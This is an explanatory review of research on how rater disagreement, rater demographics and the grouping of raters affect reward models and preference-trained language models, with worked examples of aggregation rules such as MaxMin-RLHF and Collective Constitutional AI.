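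One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason at length before answering. One student preferred that story in 37% of the pairs and another in 80%, a difference too large to be due to chance alone. In 12 of 18 analyses, the estimated variation in choices was greater between students than between story pairs. The stories in each pair were of similar quality, so taste could affect these choices more than it would in most training data.

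Ordinary training data also contain plenty of disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators had judged every pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

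The researchers read a sample of these cases to find out why raters disagreed. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting, vague prompts and matters of taste in creative writing were also common causes. Factual mistakes and similar errors contributed to only 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

These causes have no obvious connection to country or ethnicity, which may help explain why demographic labels predict so little. A connection could still exist, because the researchers classified the prompts and answers but not the raters. For example, younger raters might prefer shorter answers.

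### Crowdworkers, experts and ordinary users

Developers choose what kind of raters to use as well as which countries to recruit them from. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with experts using MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. In 2,885 cases, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners in 9.2% of those cases. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparable cases.

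Some of these reversals would occur even if the pools had identical tastes. Suppose 82% of the people in both pools favour the same answer in every pair. When two crowdworkers agree with each other and two experts agree with each other, the crowdworkers and experts would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time by chance. A comparison with shuffled pools, like the control in the toxicity experiment, would show how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise. Disagreement within the pools was large, since the two experts gave different judgements on about half of the pairs.

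The other pairs show how much the share of reversals depends on the rule for reducing a pool's ratings to one label. A rule is needed when the pool's two members disagree. Under five different rules applied to the same ratings, the share of reversals ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%.

Despite these reversals, both pools ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, because many of the disagreements cancelled out. Switching pools typically moved a model's win rate by about 1.9 percentage points. By a rough calculation, random disagreement alone would produce shifts of about 1 point in a dataset of this size, so the pools probably differ somewhat.

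Jha estimates that shifts of this size had a 28% chance of changing the order of at least two models. With ten models over the same range of win rates, the chance would rise to 86% because neighbouring models would be closer together. Reward models are trained on individual comparisons, so the agreement between the rankings is weak evidence that the two pools would produce the same preference target.

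How much expertise matters depends on the task. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts and crowdworkers who judged how empathetic written replies were. In one dataset, crowdworkers found strong expressions of understanding for the other person's experience in 50% of conversations, while experts found them in 20%. Chance can't easily explain such a one-sided gap. The annotators' written explanations suggest that the two groups understood the criteria differently.

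*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a hate speech study in which one expert agreed with the majority of crowdworkers on 88.3% of German social media comments. Agreement rose to 96.3% when the crowdworkers were unanimous. The study used a single expert and a labelling task with fairly clear categories, so its results are weaker evidence about preferences between two acceptable answers.

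Ordinary users are harder to compare with paid raters because they bring their own questions. Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than in the Arena votes, while open models such as Zephyr ranked higher. But Arena visitors asked more about programming and other practical tasks, and PRISM limited answers to about 50 words. Either difference could explain the change in rankings, even if both groups had the same preferences.

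### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some disagreement comes from individual raters being inconsistent rather than from differences between groups. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that one PRISM participant had rated the same greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

This kind of noise makes groups look less important than they are. In the memory study described earlier, participants who repeated a comparison changed their answer 32% of the time. If a person chooses A with probability q each time, their answer changes with probability 2q(1 − q). The variance due to inconsistency, q(1 − q), is half that, so it averaged 0.16. If raters as a whole split evenly, the total variance is 0.25, and inconsistency accounts for 64% of it. In the 60–40 example, the gap between groups would then account for 4% of the total variance but 11% of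 the variance from stable preferences.

Inconsistent raters can also shift the results in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher than the other half on a 100-point scale. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

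That is a surprisingly large composition effect. But the team counted raters as inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot within a theme such as self-harm. Raters who carefully separate mild prompts from severe ones would also vary more, so the excluded raters may include some of the most discerning. Age, ethnicity, politics and other characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting from particular groups.

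The unit of analysis hardly mattered in one part of the same study. The team collected 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had rated an identical prompt and answer more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases by likely cause and calculated the average gap twice, first weighting each comparison equally and then weighting each annotator equally.

| Likely cause | Cases | Average gap, comparisons weighted equally | Average gap, annotators weighted equally |
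|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | 36.5 | 36.8 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | 33.5 |
| Confusion about the task | 4 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| All cases | 44 | 35.0 | 33.2 |

Weighting people differently changed the average within each category by less than one point, because people with several cases had gaps about as large as those of people with only one.

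The overall average fell by 1.8 points although no category average fell, so the weights must have changed the mix of categories. People with several cases probably had more of them in the first category, where the gaps were largest, so giving each person equal weight reduced that category's influence. This resembles Simpson's paradox, though the effect here is small.

These figures measure how much people contradict themselves, not which answers they prefer, so they don't show that weighting by annotator is harmless in training. Each annotator's ratings form a very small group, so the earlier formula for equal group weights still applies. Giving every annotator the same weight changes the preference target only if people who rate a lot prefer different answers from people who rate a little.

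## Whether group differences reach reward models and trained models

Differences between rater groups affect a language model only if they persist through training. To look for them, some researchers train the same model on different people's ratings and compare the results, while others check whose views a finished reward model's scores match.

### Training on one group at a time

In the most detailed experiment of the first kind, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated each one on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 answers came from a language model without safety filtering,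 so some were offensive.

Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, so if half of women would call an answer toxic, about 45% of men would. For emotional awareness, the odds of giving a higher rating were 27% greater for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% greater for Black participants than for White participants.

The team then used Direct Preference Optimization to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. The two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and rated them yes or no for emotional awareness.

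| Ratings used in training | Behaviour measured | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female instead of male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The first means the judge rated about five more answers in every hundred as emotionally aware, which is more than half the 0.083 gain from training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings. The toxicity difference is about a seventh of the reduction from training on everyone's toxicity ratings.

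The results were consistent across the seven models, so they don't depend on any one model. But all seven were trained on ratings from the same participants, and a new sample might give different results. The 138 Black participants supplied only 690 ratings of emotional awareness, spread over 1,761 answers. Only about a third of those answers would also appear in a random White sample of the same size, so the two sets of models learned largely from different answers. The experiment is good evidence that changing the raters can change a model, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect for these particular groups.

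### Why higher ratings led to lower scores

Conservative and Black participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because Direct Preference Optimization learns from pairs of answers. Ali and colleagues treated the answer with the higher rating for emotional awareness as the better one, so a group's average rating has no direct effect. A hypothetical example shows how little the average reveals:

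| Raters | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Average rating | What training learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 4 | 3 | Prefer answer 2 |
| Lenient | 3 | 5 | 4 | Prefer answer 2 |
| Very lenient | 5 | 5 | 5 | Nothing |
| Different taste | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | Prefer answer 1 |

In all three real comparisons, the model trained on the harsher group's ratings scored better. Women rated the answers as more toxic, and the models trained on their ratings were less toxic. This may be because lenient raters give many answers similar ratings, as in the third row, so the model has less to learn from.

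Alternatively, the groups may understand emotional awareness differently, and the AI judge's standard may be closer to that of liberal and White participants. If so, a lower score wouldn't mean that the model is worse for conservative or Black users. Two human experts agreed with the judge 85% of the time on 50 answers, but this doesn't show whose standard it applied. To find out, the team would need people from each group to rate the trained models' answers.

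### Merging conflicting ratings

About three people rated each answer, and in 85% of cases they didn't all give the same rating. Ali and colleagues tested five ways to handle these disagreements, again with the AI judge. The dataset's size and rate of disagreement determine the number of labels in the table.

| Method | Labels | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
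| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with unanimous ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

The unanimous ratings had about a twentieth as many labels as the full dataset. The team equalised the amount of data when comparing demographic groups but doesn't report doing so here, so the poor result for unanimous ratings could come simply from having less data.

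Averaging, majority voting and using one rater all leave one label per answer, so they allow a fairer comparison. Averaging did much better than the other two. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. A simpler possible explanation is that an average of three ratings is less noisy than a single one. Majority voting may have reduced the noise very little. If ratings were spread evenly over the five points, three raters would all disagree 48% of the time, and the "majority" would then be one of their ratings chosen at random.

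Keeping every rating is equivalent to taking a majority in groups of one, while majority voting puts everyone who rated an answer into one group. Comparing the two resembles a test of a scale effect because the groups get larger while the ratings stay the same, but majority voting also cuts the number of labels by two thirds. Using only one rater's rating makes the same cut without any voting, and it did slightly worse than majority voting. Most of the loss from majority voting probably comes from having fewer and noisier labels.

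Majority labels can also change which answer training favours, because they replace the Borda ranking with a Copeland ranking. An overall toxicity score can't show whether that happened.

Toxicity depended more on the method than on whether the ratings came from men or women. Majority voting lost 0.084 of the reduction in toxicity, and replacing the five-point scale with a two-point one lost 0.044, although that change also left out neutral ratings. At least on this measure, developers could therefore lose more by simplifying ratings than they gain by recruiting a balanced pool.

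### Training on a representative panel

A developer can also change who the raters are by drawing a balanced panel from a larger pool. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) drew 145 PRISM participants by sortition, the random selection with quotas used to form citizens' assemblies. The panel roughly matched US adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.

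One version of the method trains only on the panel's preferences. The other keeps everyone's preferences and weights each person by their chance of being selected. If π_i is person i's chance of selection, L_i is the average training penalty on that person's comparisons, and the panel has k members, then

expected penalty for a random panel = (1/k) × Σ π_i × L_i

The right-hand side is the weighted version's penalty, so the two versions have the same target on average, although any single panel can differ from it.

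The team trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and compared them against 75 principles that a representative US panel had written for an earlier project. The models trained on data from the 145 people ranked first, followed by the weighted version and then the version trained on the whole pool without weights. The advantage grew with model size. Six ways of calculating the ranking put the models trained on the 145 people's data first, but they all summarise the same evaluations, so they aren't independent confirmations.

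The weighted version's rank below the panel probably has little to do with representativeness, since both have the same expected target. The 145 people drawn for the panel may have happened to suit the principles, or training on the smaller dataset may have had a different effect. The weighted version's advantage over the unweighted pool is more informative, because both used everyone's data.

All of these are composition effects, but the boundaries between groups still matter indirectly. Country wasn't one of the seven quotas, so the panel that matched US demographics included people from other countries. Adding a quota for country or changing the age brackets would have changed each person's chance of selection.

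*PLURAL* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a dataset for steering models towards the values of particular countries, and reports that it contains a signal that models can learn in training. This is also a composition effect, since each country's preferences come from different people.

### Whose opinions reward models reward

Researchers who examine finished reward models usually don't know who supplied the ratings, but they can still compare the models' scores with people's opinions. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this with seven open reward models, using PRISM and 493 survey questions with answers from 60 demographic groups in the US.

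Yang gave each reward model a question with each possible answer in turn, then converted the scores into shares:

share of an answer = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all answers

The alignment measure compares these shares with the shares of people who chose each answer. It runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. For all PRISM participants together, it ranged from 0.732 for the worst reward model to 0.930 for the best. Alignment varied much more between reward models than between demographic groups.

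The order of the groups was more stable. If one reward model matched a group in the US survey relatively well, the others usually did too, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Agreement among the models was highest for groups defined by income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and low for ethnicity (0.30). The reward models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best.

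These figures are hard to interpret because the shares depend on how widely a reward model spreads its scores. Suppose two reward models score answer A above answer B, one by 0.2 and the other by 2. The formula gives A a share of 55% for the first model and 88% for the second. If people are split 55–45 in favour of A, the first model seems far better aligned, although both models prefer the same answer.

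The order of the groups could have a similar cause. A reward model that gives the possible answers nearly equal scores will look closer to a group whose members disagree than to one whose members agree. Yang found relatively poor alignment with some religious groups and with people at the political extremes, who may well answer more uniformly, so the results don't necessarily mean that reward models favour Southern opinions.

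Yang also tried to steer the reward models by describing a demographic group in the prompt. Three ways of doing this had effect sizes of only 0.064 to 0.148, and most reward models matched the target group better without the description. A developer therefore can't count on a prompt to make up for missing raters. Yang collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may respond differently.

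### Demographic skew in reward models

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often nine reward models agreed with individual PRISM participants about which of two answers was better. For each characteristic, the table gives the gap the paper found between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of agreement, in percentage points.

| Participants grouped by | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Average over nine reward models |
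|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 11.6 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 |

The gap in agreement rates between the highest and lowest groups depends on how the researchers group people. Merging two groups can narrow the gap but never widen it, because their combined rate lies between the two original rates. Splitting a group can only widen the gap or leave it unchanged. Religion has many categories, some with few participants, so it would tend to show a larger gap than gender even if both mattered equally. This scale effect would occur in an audit even if the reward model and the ratings stayed the same.

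Many of the gaps were statistically significant, but the test treated comparisons from the same participant as independent, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. Participants also chose their own prompts, so some groups may simply have asked about subjects on which reward models do worse.

In a second test, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of various groups, then had reward models score the answers. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33, Muslim answers −7.08 and Buddhist answers −7.23. Answers from a non-binary perspective averaged −6.02, and those from a female perspective −5.47. Because GPT-4o wrote all the answers, the scores may reflect its stereotypes of these groups or differences in how well it wrote for them.

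Li and colleagues suggest that uneven recruitment of raters causes these differences. That is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they didn't know who had rated the training data. The reward models could also have picked up such preferences from the text used to train the underlying language models.

The team then trained two reward models to give more similar scores to answers from different groups. The average gap in agreement fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percentage points for one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for the other. The models' scores on standard tests of chat, safety and reasoning fell by 3 to 11 points. Some loss is unsurprising, because a reward model could remove all differences between groups by giving every answer the same score, but it would then be useless for training.

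### Which differences training passes on

Some differences in a reward model's scores have no effect on the language model. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test that kept the answer the same and changed only the race or gender given in the prompt. Answers originally written for a prompt that gave the race as white scored 0.331 higher with that prompt than with the Black version. Answers written for the Black version also scored higher with the white one, by 0.153.

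The average of the two figures, 0.242, is a general bonus for white prompts. Half the difference between them, 0.089, is a bonus for answers that match the prompt they were written for. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training method, compares a group of answers to the same prompt, so the general bonus cancels out. The bonus for matching answers remains, so training rewards the model for tailoring its answers to the user's race.

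Li and colleagues compared answers to the same question, so a difference like the one between non-religious and Muslim answers would affect training, but only if the language model produces both kinds of answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that models' answers are often too similar for training to pick up differing values.

A group's preferences can also lose influence when the reward model is fitted. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, ordinary fitting weights each person's preferences by how uncertain that person's choices are. If someone chooses an answer with probability q, the uncertainty is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a person who is evenly split, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. People with very strong preferences therefore count for less than they would in an average of everyone's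 benefits.

For example, suppose 70% of people value answer A more than answer B by 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and 30% value B more by 5. On average, people value B more by 0.8. But A wins about 51% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives A the higher score. If the 30% all belong to one country, that country's strong preference is already underweighted in the reward model before the language model is trained. Redrawing the groups wouldn't correct this under pooled training, because the raters' choices stay the same.

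### Same ratings, different groups

No published study appears to have kept the same human ratings, regrouped the raters, retrained a reward model or language model, and compared the results. Several experiments come close, but each omits part of this test.

The toxicity experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues included a zoning change, because its control shuffled annotators among the groups while keeping their ratings the same. The shuffling made no significant difference to how well the classifier predicted individual ratings, the only outcome the team measured. They didn't combine the predictions into a group result, which is the step where a partition effect would arise.

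*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) grouped the same raters by demographics and by descriptions of their values. Groups based on values predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size, and using more groups improved the predictions. The grouping therefore affects how much information about individuals it preserves, but the experiment didn't test whether it changes which answer training favours.

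Other studies keep the groups fixed and vary the rule for combining their preferences. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares ways to combine rewards from separate groups during training. Kirk and colleagues applied several ranking methods to the same PRISM ratings and found that models in the middle of the ranking changed places, while those at the top and bottom were fairly stable.

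Aouad and colleagues come closer to testing scale by dividing the same users into different numbers of clusters. But the users are simulated, and the researchers fit a reward function rather than train a language model.

The missing experiment matters little for ordinary pooled training, because the training penalty doesn't depend on the groups. A difference after regrouping would point to a change in weights, random variation between training runs or a software mistake. The experiment matters more for methods that first reduce each group to a winner or a separate score. The arithmetic proves that regrouping can reverse these methods' results, and the experiments by Ali and Sana and their colleagues suggest that changes in the ratings can reach the model. Neither shows how often a realistic choice of groups would change a model's behaviour, or by how much.

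The effect of how raters are grouped could be larger than the 0.035 difference between training on women's and men's ratings. Those models learned from individual ratings, whereas a majority vote in each group can turn a small difference in preferences into opposite labels. The effect could also be close to zero if each group resembles the whole pool.

Researchers could test this directly on the prompts in the Community Alignment dataset that at least ten annotators judged. They could divide those annotators by age and then by politics, using the same number and sizes of groups both times. They would then keep each group's majority choice and train a reward model on each set of labels. They would also need to train on many random divisions to see how much the results vary by chance. With about ten annotators per prompt, most groups would contain only two to five people, so random variation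 could easily hide a small effect.

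## Training methods that treat rater groups separately

When all ratings are pooled for training, a large group of raters can outvote a small one. To prevent this, researchers have developed methods that take a list of groups as input along with the ratings. With these methods, regrouping the same raters can change what the model is trained to prefer, and the change depends on what each method calculates for a group.

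### Training for the worst-off group

A worst-off-group rule scores each answer by how satisfied its least satisfied group is, then chooses the answer with the highest score. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this rule in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first proved that a single reward model must differ by at least a certain amount from the one that would suit a particular group. This minimum rises as the group's share of the ratings falls and as its preferences become more unusual.

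Their tests with simulated raters fit this result. When the two groups were the same size, a pooled reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large as the other, the model predicted 72% of the larger group's choices and 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing. This is a composition effect, since the mix of raters changed.

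The training method has three steps:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each group's ratings.
2. Have the language model generate answers, and calculate their average score under each reward model.
3. Update the language model to raise the lowest of these averages, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Then return to step 2.

*MPO* (2025) relates this objective to training on a weighted average of the groups' rewards. Choosing the weights to minimize that average would put all the weight on the group with the lowest reward. The group boundaries therefore help determine whose ratings count at each step.

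The example with 300 raters shows how much depends on those boundaries. In block 1, 99% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but only 20% do in blocks 2 and 3. The table gives each answer's support in the group that likes it least.

| Groups | Lowest support for A | Lowest support for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool | 46.3% | 53.7% | B |
| 1, 2 and 3 separate | 20% | 1% | **A** |
| 1 separate, 2 and 3 merged | 20% | 1% | **A** |
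| 1 and 2 merged, 3 separate | 20% | 40.5% | B |

With three groups, A wins because almost all raters in block 1 reject B. Merging blocks 1 and 2 puts these raters in a group where 40.5% prefer B, so B wins. Merging blocks 2 and 3 has no effect, because their members have the same preferences and the rule doesn't depend on group size. A would still win even if blocks 2 and 3 had 10,000 raters each.

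Merging groups can raise an answer's lowest support but never reduce it. Splitting groups has the opposite effect. If every rater were a separate group, any answer that even one person opposed would have a lowest support of zero, and the rule couldn't choose between two such answers.

### Deciding which group is worst off

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If it gave A and B equally often, each of the 300 raters would get the answer they prefer half the time. That is higher than both the 20% minimum in the table and the 40.5% minimum after the merger. A worst-off-group rule that measured satisfaction this way would therefore select a coin toss whenever two groups had opposite majorities.

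MaxMin-RLHF compares reward scores across rater groups. Adding the same number to all of one group's scores would make that group look better off without changing how well the scores fit its ratings. For a fair comparison, the developer has to decide what a score of zero means in each group.

In the example, the gap between A and B is 4.60 in block 1 and −1.39 in the other two blocks. Suppose each block's favourite answer scores zero. Block 1 loses 4.60 whenever the model gives B, and the other blocks lose 1.39 whenever it gives A. The average losses are equal when the model gives A 77% of the time. The table shows the results for three choices of zero point, without the penalty for drift.

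| Answer that scores zero in each group | Model gives A, three groups | Model gives A, blocks 1 and 2 merged |
|---|---|---|
| The group's favourite | 77% | 22% |
| The group's least favourite | 23% | 78% |
| Neither (the two scores average zero) | 50% | 50% |

The merger can move the model strongly towards B, strongly towards A, or not at all. Pooled training avoids this problem because it never compares one group's score with another's.

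The experiments with MaxMin-RLHF don't show how well it handles real conflicts between rater groups. In one, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy test because neither group cared about the other's criterion, so one review could please both.

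In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated 60 raters, split evenly between two groups, for each of three datasets. The table shows the trained models' win rates against the original model, averaged over the three datasets.

| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, ten times as many raters from group A | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Pooled, equal numbers | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

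Balancing the pool raised group B's win rate by 7.5 points, and MaxMin-RLHF added another 4.3. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so the second gain could easily be due to chance.

### Comparing training losses instead of scores

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) compares groups by how badly the language model fits their choices, so it needs no separate reward scores. Let L_g be the average Direct Preference Optimization penalty on group g's comparisons, and μ_g the group's weight. One version of the method minimises

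(1 − χ) × Σ μ_g × L_g + χ × (the largest L_g)

The developer sets χ between 0, which gives ordinary weighted training, and 1, which counts only the group with the worst fit. If each group's weight matches its share of the ratings and the model's input doesn't identify who is asking, regrouping the raters can't change the weighted term. Any effect of the grouping then comes from the worst-group term.

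When a share p of a group prefers answer A to answer B, the group's average penalty is log(1 + e^d) − p × d, where d is the model's score gap in favour of A. If one group mostly prefers A and another mostly prefers B, moving d away from zero in either direction raises the penalty for one of them. With χ = 1, the best choice is therefore d = 0, and the model stays where it started. All three ways of dividing the 300 raters into groups produce this tie, while a single pool puts B ahead by 0.15.

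The method can also give the model a group label, so it learns different answers for different groups. The largest penalty can then be misleading, because part of it comes from disagreement within the group, which training cannot remove. The lowest achievable penalty is 0.06 for block 1 and 0.50 for blocks 2 and 3. For blocks 1 and 2 combined it is 0.68, so training would focus on the merged group only because its members disagree.

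Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, make the related objection that limiting the largest penalty doesn't show that the other groups are doing well. A group with a lower penalty could still be far from its best possible result.

### Weights that follow each group's past results

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) presents a more recent method for federated training that is meant to help the worst-off group without ignoring the others. A central server sends the language model's answers to each group and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for each answer.

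APPA keeps a running score for each group, equal to 80% of the previous running score plus 20% of the group's latest average. A group with running score h gets a weight proportional to e^((1 − h)/0.1), so two groups with running scores of 0.6 and 0.8 would get weights of 88% and 12%. If the developer split the second group into two identical halves, the weights would become 79%, 11% and 11%, and the worst-off group would lose influence even though nobody's preferences or scores had changed.

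The method uses these weights only while the groups' scores are far enough apart. For each question, it divides the standard deviation of the group scores by their mean to get c, then calculates an index, 1/(1 + c²). Once the average of this index reaches 0.99, the method switches to a plain average.

Merging groups can remove the extra weight given to a low-scoring group. If three groups score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, the index is 0.978 and the first group keeps its extra weight. If the first two groups merge and their combined score is 0.6, the index rises to 0.994 and the extra weight disappears.

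Srewa and colleagues tested three small language models on opinion surveys, with countries as the groups in one dataset and US demographic groups in the other. They scored each model on how closely it matched another model's predictions of each group's survey answers. APPA improved the worst-off group's result by up to 28% compared with plain averaging, and in most cases it gave a better overall result than training only on the lowest score. The team didn't test other groupings. Each country counted as one unit whatever its population, so splitting a country or merging two would have changed the plain average too.

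### Agreement across opinion groups

Another approach is to look for statements that every group supports. Polis, an online platform for public consultation, asks people to write short statements and vote on one another's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write principles for a language model.

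The team recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes of "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The team then removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that couldn't guide training, which left 275 statements.

Polis then grouped the participants by how they had voted. It placed each person on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and divided the map using k-means, a standard clustering method. This produced two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.

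For each statement, the team estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, then multiplied the probabilities. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other supported would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If no one in one group agreed, the score would be zero, however popular the statement was in the other.

This product also depends on the grouping. Suppose the 300 raters vote on answers A and B as if they were statements, and each person agrees only with the answer they prefer:

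| Groups | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 separate | 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.2 = **0.040** | 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.006 |
| 1 and 2 merged, 3 separate | 0.595 × 0.2 = 0.119 | 0.405 × 0.8 = **0.324** |

The same merger that reversed the result of the worst-off-group rule also reverses the result of this one, for a similar reason. Before the merger, Block 1's near-total rejection of B multiplies B's score by 0.01. Merging the groups raises that factor to 0.405.

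Unlike the worst-off-group rule, the product can change when a group splits into identical halves. Suppose 95% of one group and 78% of another support statement X, while 86% of both groups support statement Y. X scores 0.741 and Y scores 0.740. If the second group splits in two without any change in opinion, the 78% counts twice, so X falls to 0.578 while Y falls to 0.636, and Y now scores higher.

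The team chose the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. With two groups, a statement could reach it with 85% support in each, but with three groups it would need 90%. Because the team was counting ideas, it would probably have lowered the cut-off for three groups, but the ranking of the statements could still have changed.

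*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose govern the model. This is only partly right, since a statement with bare majority support would never reach 0.723. But the process protects a minority only if the clustering separates it from everyone else. If a minority made up 14% of each group and opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and pass, whereas it would score zero if the same people formed their own group.

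The chosen statements became instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A language model uses such instructions to judge answers in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method. One change to these instructions can therefore affect training on many prompts.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

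The experiment shows that different principles can change a model, but not how much the grouping contributed. The team would have had to choose principles under several groupings of the same participants to measure this. The effect might have been small, because people mostly agreed. For the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points. Regrouping would matter most for divisive statements and those close to the cut-off. The team published the anonymised votes, so other researchers could recalculate the list with different groups.

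### Groups learned from ratings

Polis groups people by their votes, and some training methods similarly group raters by their ratings. Chakraborty and colleagues start with a fixed number of reward models. They assign each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, refit each model to the raters assigned to it, and repeat until the groups stop changing. In their tests, this sorted every simulated rater correctly after four rounds.

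Such clean results are less likely when the differences are subtler. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. They clustered the raters by the wording and length of the answers each rater had chosen. The clusters matched the true groups at 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match.

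Although the three clusters were imperfect, separate reward models for them predicted 67.9% of choices, compared with 46.9% for one pooled model. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups also shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the pooled model did worse than random guessing. The paper also attributes the results to a majority dominating two minorities, although all three groups had the same number of raters.

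Learning groups in this way requires several ratings from each person. If each of the 300 raters made only one comparison, an algorithm looking for two groups would put the 139 supporters of A in one and the 161 supporters of B in the other, regardless of the raters' original blocks. Each answer would then have no support in one group, so the worst-off-group rule and the product would both end in a tie.

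Learned groups also make composition effects harder to separate from partition effects, because adding raters can move the boundaries between clusters and put existing raters in different groups. Recruiting more people in one country might therefore change how the method treats people in another, even if those people's ratings stay the same.

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, tested what happens when the clusters are wrong. Their version of Group Relative Policy Optimization compares an answer's reward with the mean of all past rewards in the user's cluster, rather than with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of those past rewards.

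Dividing rewards by their cluster's standard deviation gives some users more influence than others. If the standard deviation is 0.1 in one cluster and 0.3 in another, the same difference in reward between two answers counts three times as much for a user in the first cluster. Subtracting the cluster's mean matters less because it shifts the rewards of all answers to a prompt by the same amount, and in the idealised case that shift cancels out over many answers.

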